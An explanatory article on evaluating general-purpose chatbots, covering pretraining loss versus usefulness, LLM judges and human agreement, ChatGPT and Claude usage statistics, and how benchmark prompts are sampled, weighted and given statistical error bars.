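# Evaluating general-purpose chatbots: covering what people use them for, and scoring long answers that have no single correct text

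## What a chatbot evaluation has to measure, and why it is hard

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that takes a written request on almost any subject (the prompt) and writes an answer (the response). Evaluating a chatbot means finding out how good its responses are, usually to compare it with another chatbot or with an earlier version of itself. An evaluation needs a test set (a fixed collection of prompts) and a metric (a rule for turning each response into a number). Many metrics also need a reference answer, which somebody writes in advance, to compare with the chatbot's response.

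A chatbot is built on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, does not produce an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example from GPT-3, the company's 2020 model. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 continued with similar requests, such as explaining gravity or evolution to a six-year-old. This output is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a web page, where the user's request could be part of a list of exercises.

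InstructGPT, the retrained version, did answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the retraining. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors also ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a single quality score. They then trained the language model further to produce responses that score highly. An instruction-following chatbot, or instruction-tuned assistant, is a language model trained in broadly this way.

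### Closed and open-ended requests

"What is the capital of Peru?" is a closed question. It has one short answer, and a computer can mark the response by looking for the word "Lima". A request is open-ended if, in the wording that *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put to its human annotators, it allows for "several different, similarly valid answers". Consider three ordinary ones:

- Write a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order.
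- Summarise this one-page memo.
- "My wifi keeps dropping. What should I do?"

A programmer could write the function as a loop that keeps track of the items already seen, or as a single line that uses a built-in feature of the language. Both work, though they have almost no words in common. Two good summaries of the memo may open with different points. Good responses to the wifi question can vary even more. One lists things to try, starting with the router, while another first asks whether the connection drops on every device or only on one. The requests also differ in how they can be checked. Anyone can run the function on a few lists or compare the summary with the memo. Someone checking the wifi answer has nothing to run and no source text, and the right advice depends on facts about the user's home that the prompt leaves out.

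The border between closed and open-ended is itself a matter of judgement. *Artificial Hivemind* showed each query in its collection to three people. A majority called 89% of the queries open-ended, and at least one person in three said so of every single query. (The collection was meant to be open-ended, so 89% is no estimate of how much ordinary use is.)

Chatbots are hard to evaluate for two reasons. People use a single chatbot for more tasks than anyone can test, and one that summarises memos well may still write poor code. Most responses also have no single correct text to score against. Each problem makes the other worse, because a metric that works for one use may fail for another, so evaluators have to check the metric again for every use they add to the test set.

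For a long time, researchers in language technology avoided both problems. They built a system for one task, such as translation, and tested it against human-written references. A metric such as BLEU for translations, or ROUGE for summaries, then counted the words and word sequences that the output shared with the reference. Knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, simplified scoring further by reducing each answer to a single letter. References were still an imperfect standard, because people can summarise one document in different ways, as Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) pointed out in *Evaluation of Text Generation*. They treated human evaluation as the gold standard and automatic metrics as the cheaper substitute for day-to-day work.

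Instruction-tuned assistants have no fixed task. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the easily scored tasks that public datasets favour, made up only about 18% of the prompts customers sent to OpenAI's early models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two large compilations of public tasks, FLAN and T0. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time, and to those of the T0-trained model 79% of the time.

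*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) documented a related problem with exam scores. Training LLaMA-7B, a raw pretrained model, on about 3,000 conversations raised its score on the MMLU exam only from 35.2 to 37.3. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 mostly open-ended questions with follow-ups, more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. GPT-4 did the MT-Bench scoring, and Zheng and colleagues concede that so small a dataset may mainly have taught the model a style that GPT-4 scores highly. Even so, the two models would have looked nearly equal on exam results alone.

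### Why the loss on predicting text does not settle it

One possible measure of a chatbot is its language model's loss, which can be computed without an answer key. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the true next token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4.

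Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, and regards better prediction as the key to progress in AI generally. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for tasks such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants. Two assistants built from the same pretrained model therefore have the same pretraining loss, however much their answers to the wifi question differ.

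In Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of the second stage. A Chinese commentary on the same data, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but also a lower capability score, 137. These numbers show only that loss fails to rank finished models by capability, which is not the same as usefulness.

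The InstructGPT experiments give more direct evidence about usefulness. While GPT-3 was learning to imitate the contractors' example responses, its loss on examples held back from training stopped improving after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes anyway, because people's ratings of the responses kept rising. This may be because loss measures how well the model predicts the exact text of an example response and gives no credit for a good answer in other words, which is the same problem as scoring against an answer key. People also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although larger models generally predict text better.

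Loss can mislead even among models of equal size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, varying the training data or the training objective, and then trained each variant further on commonsense reasoning and question answering. Across all 1,225 pairs, the variant with the lower perplexity ended up ahead only 33% to 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The design probably explains part of this. Some variants had been trained to fill gaps in a text, which ordinary perplexity does not measure, and perplexity computed on such gaps predicted the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. The tasks were also mostly closed. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found that large differences in perplexity mostly disappeared once the models had trained on the tasks.

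### Scoring the responses

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) lists three well-known ways to evaluate how a model follows instructions. A program can compare the response with a small set of reference answers, either by shared words or by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from a text. People can read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second language model, called an LLM judge, can also choose between them in place of people.

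None of these methods satisfied Zhang and colleagues. To show the problem with reference answers, they give the example of a user who wants an idea for the weekend. If the reference answer suggests sports, a response that suggests dinner with friends will score very low, though nothing is wrong with it. They allow that references might work for translation or summarisation. Choosing between two responses avoids the problem with references but reduces every kind of quality to one verdict. When asked how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one model gave two sentences and another gave a long list of methods, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. The choice is also only relative, so it doesn't show whether the winning model invents facts in 1% of its responses or in half of them.

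HELM Instruct had two groups of paid workers and two language models rate every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. But Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that people tend to use such scales inconsistently, and that in some studies they agreed with each other more when they only had to choose between texts.

### Testing the metric

A metric is useful only if better responses get higher scores, and researchers check this against human judgement. *AskStream* (2026), which tests assistants that watch video, uses a typical procedure. Two people independently judged 300 randomly chosen turns, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers then compared the automatic judge's decisions with these human judgements. For open-ended tasks more broadly, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends fixing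 the automatic judges in advance and measuring their agreement with an independent human sample.

When people choose between two responses, the usual measure of a metric is human agreement, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people chose. The baseline is 50%, because a coin toss would match a person's choice half the time. A rule that ignores the content of the responses can still beat this baseline. If the preferred response comes first in 70% of the pairs, always picking the first one scores 70%, which is a good reason to shuffle the order. If a tie is a third possible verdict, random guessing gives 33%.

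No metric can agree with people 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues, whose judges were mostly graduate students, found 81% agreement on first-turn responses when they excluded ties and 63% when they included them. A metric that agrees with people on 75% of pairs is therefore closer to the practical limit than it sounds.

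A metric can exceed the human figure, as GPT-4 did in the same test with 85%. This can happen because individuals sometimes disagree with the majority. Suppose each person independently sides with the majority on 90% of pairs. Two people then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, because they agree when both side with the majority or both side against it. A metric that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time.

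Agreement also depends on which pairs go into the test. GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when the models were similar in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart, so including many unevenly matched pairs inflates the reported agreement.

When people give ratings, a metric can be tested by how well its scores correlate with theirs. The Pearson coefficient divides the covariance of the two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the metric's scores rise in a straight line with the human ratings, and 0 when there is no linear relation. In HELM Instruct, GPT-4's ratings of individual responses correlated with those of the two groups of workers at 0.66 and 0.56. When ratings were averaged over each of the seven sets of prompts, the coefficients rose to 0.85 and 0.90. Averaging partly cancels the errors on single responses, but the higher coefficients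 also come from far fewer data points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 substitutes for human raters fairly well over hundreds of examples and less reliably on any single one.

A metric that scores responses too high can still correlate strongly with human ratings, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. If nearly every response gets the top score of 5, the scores also can't distinguish a clear explanation from a muddled one. In HELM Instruct, both language models used as judges gave most responses full marks for understandability, while human raters marked them down more often.

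## What people ask chatbots to do

Most of the evidence on what people ask chatbots comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publish statistics about their users' conversations but not the conversations themselves. Researchers elsewhere rely on a few public collections of chats, which come from much narrower groups of people.

### ChatGPT, sorted by topic

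Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message from each. No person read the messages. Software removed identifying details, and then a small language model, GPT-5-mini, assigned each message to one of 24 categories. The model also saw the ten messages before each one, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. The researchers then grouped the categories into seven topics.

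The sample covers only the plans for individuals (Free, Plus and Pro). It excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, as well as the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. It also excludes logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts.

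By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, seeking information about 24%, and writing about 24%. Practical guidance means advice fitted to the user, such as a training plan for the Boston Marathon. Seeking information means asking for facts that would be the same for everyone, such as the race's qualifying times.

The finer categories are available only as totals for the whole period. Tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, and how-to advice, which includes wifi problems, for 8.5%. Programming accounted for 4.2%, mathematical calculation for 3%, data analysis for 0.4%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Programming's share was probably below 4.2% by the end of the period, because all technical help had shrunk to about 5%.

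OpenAI has since extended the series to September 2026, with a million messages from each month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the released files, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports the figure for seeking information. The table's first two columns of figures come from Chatterji and colleagues, and the last comes from the new release.

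| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | about 20% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 12% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia (mostly images) | 2% | 7% | 8.8% |

The two series differ slightly where they overlap. For July 2024, the new release has practical guidance at 26.1% instead of 29%, writing at 34.1% instead of 36%, and technical help at 13.5% instead of 12%. OpenAI gave the classifier the same instructions both times, so the gaps must have other causes, such as different sampling or the 28-day averaging in the original study. Differences of two or three points between years are therefore too small to interpret, but the falls in writing and technical help are much larger.

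Daily requests to ChatGPT for technical help more than doubled between June 2024 and June 2025, even though their share of all messages fell from 12% to 5%. People sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later, so technical help requests rose from roughly 54 million a day to roughly 131 million.

Many programmers have also moved to tools that the data leave out. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that coding through the API and through autonomous coding agents has grown very fast. In an update on early 2026, OpenAI noted that its figures exclude Codex, its coding agent, which is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. On its page for the October release, *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

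Image requests have grown the most in relative terms, and their share varies by country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia made up 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, according to Rijo.

### How far to trust the categories

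With a sample this large, the random error in programming's 4.2% share is only about 0.04 percentage points either way. Classification errors can be much larger. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other messages as programming, it would add almost one percentage point to that share.

Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels on chats from WildChat, one of the public collections, and report that the model's guesses correlated highly with people's. A blog post about their methods, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, is less impressed. It reports that the check used only 149 conversations, which is about six per category, and that the human labellers often disagreed about the topic. Their kappa was 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

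κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases in which the labellers agree, and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 10%, a kappa of 0.46 would mean they chose the same label only about 51% of the time. A classifier can't be shown to be very accurate when people disagree this much about the right label.

Some of the disagreement comes from the categories themselves. OpenAI has published the classifier's full instructions, which include example messages. A request for anniversary gift ideas falls under creative ideation, part of practical guidance, while the question of what to do for a tenth anniversary falls under relationships and personal reflection, part of self-expression. "How do black holes work?" is tutoring, but "What is regenerative agriculture?" is a search for specific information. Slides for a tax law conference count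 as multimedia. In each case, a small change in wording or format moves the message to a different one of the seven topics, so grouping the categories into topics doesn't remove the problem.

One of the study's best-known results, that two thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change a text the user supplied, depends on such a choice. Chatterji and colleagues get this figure by adding up editing, translation, and "argument or summary generation". But the classifier's instructions define the last category as arguments or summaries "on topics not provided in detail by the user", such as an essay about Abraham Lincoln, which would be new text. Without this category, the share falls to a little over half. That may be too low, since the model may have put summaries of pasted documents, like the memo in the earlier example, under the same label.

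The study also sorts messages by what the user wants. It found that users were asking for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and were only expressing a thought or feeling in 11%. Thoughtful Technologist tried the classifier on a question about how to make an email look more professional. The classifier labeled it "asking", although the user may well have wanted a rewritten email. The difference matters to test writers because advice about an email and a finished email need different marking.

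Labels designed to describe jobs are even less useful to a test writer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces data from nearly 100 countries on 165 work activities based on a US government database of occupations. In the 2025 study, which used a similar scheme, the largest group was "getting information", with 19.3% of messages, and it could include both a one-line fact and a two-page briefing.

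### Claude, sorted by output

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report that sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by the main thing Claude produced. It covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations.

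These figures are compatible with OpenAI's, but the two sets can't be compared directly because the companies categorize requests differently. OpenAI counts a request for help with a cover letter as writing, whether the user wants a draft or comments on an existing one. Anthropic could count the draft as a document and the comments as guidance. OpenAI files the tax slides under multimedia, while Anthropic would count them as a presentation, which it groups with written deliverables.

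Coding is the only area where the gap between Claude and ChatGPT use is too large for differing definitions to explain. OpenAI's programming category is broad and includes questions such as how inheritance works in Java, which may call for an explanation with no code to run. Anthropic would probably count many of those as explanations. Yet code and technical work made up about 17% of Claude conversations, while all technical help made up under 5% of ChatGPT messages a few months later.

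Differences in which traffic was counted explain only part of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. When both companies published usage reports in September 2025, The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* attributed the gap to API traffic, which Anthropic had included and OpenAI had not. But Anthropic's 2026 figure of about a sixth excludes both the API and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and is still several times OpenAI's.

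Chatterji and colleagues compare their 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT with an earlier Anthropic finding of 33% among work-related Claude conversations, and attribute the difference partly to who uses each product. The gap is smaller but remains when only work is counted, since technical help was about 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025. A larger share of Claude use also seems to be for work. Personal use made up around 35% of its chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, whereas about two thirds of ChatGPT messages in September 2026 were unrelated to work.

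People ask the same chatbot for very different things at work and in their personal lives. When people used Claude for work, 20% of conversations produced a document or report and 9% an explanation. In personal conversations, 6% produced a document or report and 25% an explanation. Two chatbots with identical abilities could therefore show quite different usage just because more people use one of them for work.

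What people ask for also varies with the date and time of day. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but the 2026 report samples continuously. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a log from that week alone would make tax advice look like a major use of chatbots. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at six in the evening as they are on average.

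### What to count when agents do the work

An agent is a chatbot that carries out a long task with little input from the user, for example by writing files and running programs. Agents make it harder to define one "use". Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give 13 requests in the first case and one in the second for the same kind of result.

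Counting conversations would treat the two blog posts equally, but it would also give a ten-second question the same weight as an afternoon spent building an app. OpenAI's study weights conversations this way because it sampled one message from each. An alternative is to count the tokens that the model reads and writes. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. By that measure, one app counts for at least 15 explanations, and coding would make up a far larger share of use than in any of the percentages above.

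The right unit depends on the purpose. Messages or conversations suit testing how well a chatbot serves people in ordinary chat, while tokens are closer to the cost of computing. But as more work moves to agents, statistics from chat windows will cover less of what people use these models for. Some of the apparent decline in coding already comes from this shift.

### Public conversation logs

Company statistics contain no prompts, which makes them less useful for building a test. Public logs let researchers read the messages, define their own categories, check a classifier's mistakes and reuse real requests as test questions.

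WildChat contains a million conversations, which the Allen Institute for AI collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models through its own chatbot. Users agreed to the publication of their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million conversations, with 25 models, from 2023. They come from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

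The people in these logs had to find a research site and be willing to use it. This favours enthusiasts and people looking for free access, and probably excludes most people who use a chatbot through a phone app. Anyone with a medical problem or a confidential contract had good reason not to use the site. Both collections also began before image generation, web search and agents became standard in chatbots, so they contain few examples of the uses that have grown most since.

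Requests to chatbots can vary widely. In 2024, Washington Post reporters Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* quotes their results: 21% creative writing and role play, 18% homework help, 17% search and similar inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding.

Creative writing and role play were much rarer in ChatGPT than in WildChat. Games and role play made up 0.4% of messages in Chatterji and colleagues' data. Fiction was the least common of the five writing categories, so it can't have exceeded a fifth of all writing, or about 7% of messages even when writing was at its peak. The WildChat figure is about three times the highest possible ChatGPT figure. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin for a sample of 458 is only about four points. Some of the gap may come from how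 the reporters defined their categories, but a test built from WildChat prompts without correcting the mix would probably contain too many stories. The gap also means that OpenAI's classifier was checked on a different mix of requests from the one it was meant to sort.

### How much of this could have an answer key

Neither company reports how many requests have a single correct answer. The numbers that follow are rough estimates inferred from the categories, and nobody has measured them directly.

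Seeking information accounts for about 20% of ChatGPT messages, translation for about 4.5%, and mathematical calculation for about 3%. These are the obvious candidates for requests with an answer that somebody could write down in advance. If all of them had such an answer, the total would be a little under 30% of messages.

OpenAI's classifier instructions list six examples of requests for specific information, and only two have a short, definite answer. One asks for the name of a song from a line of its lyrics, and the other asks which teams are in this month's Champions League final. Requests to hear about Marie Curie or recent breakthroughs in cancer research could have many good answers. If a third of information requests have a short, definite answer, they make up about 7% of all messages, and adding calculations brings the share of messages with such answers to about 10%. Translating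 single phrases adds some more, but translating whole letters adds much less.

So perhaps 10% to 30% of requests could have an answer key, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. The one-third figure is little better than a guess, because the examples are illustrations rather than a sample of real messages. Some homework questions with definite answers may have been counted as tutoring, which would push the estimate up. But a key for questions like the one about the football final would need constant updating. The 18% that Ouyang and colleagues found for classification and question answering falls within the range.

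Programming does not belong in the estimate because many different programs can solve the same task, so comparing an answer with a stored program is a poor way to score it. If the standard were whether a computer can check the answer, programming would add about four points.

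## Choosing and weighting test questions so that they cover real use

A benchmark is a set of prompts together with a way of scoring the responses. Anyone who builds one for chatbots has to pick a few hundred prompts from the billions that people send, and decide how much each kind should count. Coverage usually means how well the chosen prompts represent the uses that the benchmark is meant to test.

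Few benchmark builders have sampled their questions in a way that would make them representative. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, including 7.0% that used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a test, illustrates the risk of relying on such data. Contestants have no calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a good AIME score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers.

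### From a chat log to a list of questions

If an evaluator draws 500 prompts from a log of a million conversations, it matters a good deal whose conversations they are. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts within the public log WildChat. They used MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text by their embeddings and is near 0 when the collections are very different. Prompts from different months scored 0.54 on average, while those from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. A few heavy users could account for part of the geographical gap, because one person who reuses a template can dominate a city's prompts.

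Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. In one case, a model trained on months 0 to 3 of the log answered prompts from month 7. It won about 30% of comparisons and lost 53% against a model whose training data ran up to month 7. Better example responses in the later data may explain some of this gap. The experiment is about training, so it doesn't show that a test built from old prompts would rank chatbots wrongly, but it does suggest that prompts from one year or country are a poor substitute for another's.

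Next, the evaluator removes duplicates. If 3,000 people ask how long to boil an egg, the test needs the question only once. But all 3,000 requests count toward the share of how-to advice, so the evaluator should calculate category shares before removing duplicates. Duplicates from a single person are harder to handle. Someone who runs the same template thousands of times makes a use look more widespread than it is, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count messages or people.

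Removing private data can also distort the mix of test questions. Requests to edit or summarise a text often contain the user's own emails or contracts, so an evaluator who discards every prompt with personal details will lose more of these requests than of any other kind. Replacing the details with invented ones keeps the request in the test, but someone then has to check that the text still makes sense.

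A language model can sort the remaining prompts into categories, though it will make the errors described in the previous section. The evaluator then samples from each category, in proportion to its share of the prompts or in another ratio. People can check the labels of the 500 prompts that end up in the test, though not all million.

Many builders also filter for difficulty, because a prompt that every chatbot answers well costs money to score but doesn't help tell them apart. But filtering changes the mix of requests. If 50 of 1,000 requests are about programming, and half of those are hard but only a tenth of the others are, the filter leaves 25 programming requests and 95 others. Programming's share rises from 5% to 21%.

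The meaning of the score also changes. A chatbot that succeeds on 60% of those 120 hard requests and 98% of the 880 easy ones succeeds on 93% of the whole. Both figures are useful, but people who read "60% on real user requests" will probably think it covers all the requests, not just the hard ones.

### Weights can decide the ranking

The overall score is a weighted sum of the category scores:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₖsₖ*

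Here *s*₁ is the average score in the first of *k* categories, *w*₁ is that category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A plain average over all the questions also weights each category, by its share of the questions, even if nobody chose those weights.

Suppose model A is much better at coding and model B is somewhat better at everything else. Which model scores higher overall can depend on how much weight coding questions get.

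| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 60 |
| Writing | 60 | 66 |
| Advice | 60 | 66 |
| Overall, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% | 70 | 63 |
| Overall, with weights of 5%, 45% and 50% | 61 | 65.7 |

The responses are the same in the last two rows. A scores 20 points higher than B on coding and 6 points lower on the rest, so it leads whenever coding has more than 6/26, or about 23%, of the weight. B leads with ChatGPT's mix of uses, which is about 4% programming. B also leads, but by less than two points, with the mix in Claude's chat and Cowork products, which is about a sixth programming. A is clearly the better choice for a company that mostly wants help with software.

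An evaluator who publishes only the overall score has chosen the weights for the reader. Publishing the category scores and weights too takes no extra work, and it lets readers apply their own weights.

### How many questions each category needs

A test of 500 prompts drawn in proportion to ChatGPT use would include 21 on programming, which makes up 4.2% of use, and only two on data analysis, which makes up 0.4%.

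If each response simply succeeds or fails, the standard error of the success rate, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of prompts. With 21 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either side, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. Getting the standard error down to 3 points takes 0.25/0.03², or about 278 programming prompts. A proportional sample would need some 6,600 prompts in total to contain that many.

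Testing two chatbots on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because some prompts are hard for both. Suppose each succeeds half the time, and on 20% of prompts only one of them succeeds. With 21 shared prompts, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is √(0.2/21), or just under 10 percentage points. With a separate set of 21 prompts for each chatbot, it would be about 15 points. With 278 shared prompts, it falls to 2.7 points.

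The evaluator can get by with fewer prompts by oversampling the small category and correcting for it afterwards. Adding 257 programming prompts to the original 500 gives a total of 757. Programming is now 37% of the test but still only 4.2% of use, so without reweighting it would count for far too much in the overall score. Each programming response therefore gets a weight of 0.042/0.37, or about 0.11, and each of the others gets about 1.5. The standard error is then 3 points for the programming score and still about 2.2 for the overall score.

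All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) points out that results on prompts from the same benchmark are commonly correlated, partly because the prompts resemble each other. If the 278 programming prompts came in groups of ten near-variants, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within a group, they would be worth only about 75 independent prompts. The standard error would be nearly 6 points instead of 3.

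Readers rarely get any of these figures. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Frequency, value or harm

When evaluators weight test questions by how often people make each kind of request, a single request for a recipe counts as much as a single request for help with a tenancy dispute. An evaluator might give more weight to requests where a good answer is worth more or a bad one does more damage.

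One possible measure of a task's value is what employers pay for the work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to a US government database of occupations. Most of the tasks fell under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. Legal work, which they estimate is 70% digital, made up 0.3%. Management is even more underrepresented when jobs are weighted by pay as well as by headcount. GPT-5 did the matching, and two people who checked 90 examples agreed with it about 90% of the time.

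A large test set isn't necessarily broad. GDPval's 220 professional tasks fall into 48% of the categories in the researchers' classification of work domains, while WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks fall into 9%.

Payroll is a crude measure of value for a chatbot test, though. It measures what human work costs, which may have little to do with how much value a chatbot adds to that work. It also leaves out personal use, which makes up most ChatGPT messages. Wang and colleagues note that better software engineering could speed up work in other fields, which is a reason to give coding more weight than its share of jobs.

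An evaluator can weight test questions by harm, multiplying the frequency of each kind of request by the damage a bad answer would do. Suppose that 2% of requests concern medicines and that a bad answer there is 20 times as damaging as elsewhere. Questions about medicines then get 29% of the total weight (2 × 20 = 40, out of 40 + 98 = 138). But the figure of 20 is a guess, and using 5 instead would reduce their share to 9%.

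Even if medicine questions carry 29% of the weight, the average isn't safe to rely on. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers to one medicine question in twenty loses only about a point and a half overall, and slightly better emails can make up for that. For serious harms, it seems better to set a separate minimum standard and use the average to measure ordinary usefulness.

### How the best-known test sets chose their prompts

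Four collections dominated the automatic testing of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and their builders went about it in quite different ways.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench by hand in 2023, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. This equal split gives maths and coding a quarter of the score, whereas programming and calculation make up about 7% of ChatGPT messages. Ten questions are also far too few to score any one category reliably. If they were marked pass or fail, the standard error at a 50% success rate would be 16 percentage points.

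AlpacaEval, which a group at Stanford released the same year, has 805 instructions from five earlier test sets. The largest share, 252 instructions, comes from a set that researchers wrote for the Self-Instruct project, and another 80 come from the test for the Vicuna chatbot. The weight of each source therefore depends on how big the older set happened to be. Many of the instructions were also easy, like asking for the capital of Australia.

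Arena-Hard (2024) started from about 200,000 prompts written by Chatbot Arena users. Software grouped the prompts by topic into thousands of clusters, and a language model graded them on seven qualities, including complexity, specificity and the need for expert knowledge. The final 500 prompts came from 250 high-scoring clusters, two from each, so a common topic counted no more than a rare one. The grading also favoured technical prompts. WildBench (Lin and colleagues) reports that more than half of Arena-Hard was coding and debugging. A second version in 2025 added 250 creative writing prompts.

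WildBench (2024) has 1,024 tasks from WildChat. It removed near-duplicates, had several language models rate how difficult each task was, dropped the tasks rated easy, and had people review the rest. These tasks are closer to real use than a hand-written list because people actually sent them. But they come from WildChat's unusual users, and the difficulty filter removes many of the simple requests that make up ordinary use.

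By 2026, developers were reporting long lists of specialised tests instead of a single chatbot score. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company behind the Doubao chatbot. Its main table for text lists 28 benchmarks, of which thirteen test maths, coding, science or general reasoning. Five test how well the model follows complex instructions, four test knowledge, and the other six are internal tests of commercial uses such as customer support and teaching. None of the four older collections appears in the results tables.

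Researchers still use chat logs. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes both its prompts and its standard of quality from them. The standard is what users expected, extracted from the feedback they gave in later messages.

### What audits of coverage have found

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared the benchmarks that developers report with what people do at work. They began with a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and sorted the tasks where ChatGPT could save the most time into six capabilities. They then applied the same labels to the 100 most common tasks in a dataset of four million Claude prompts. These tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts.

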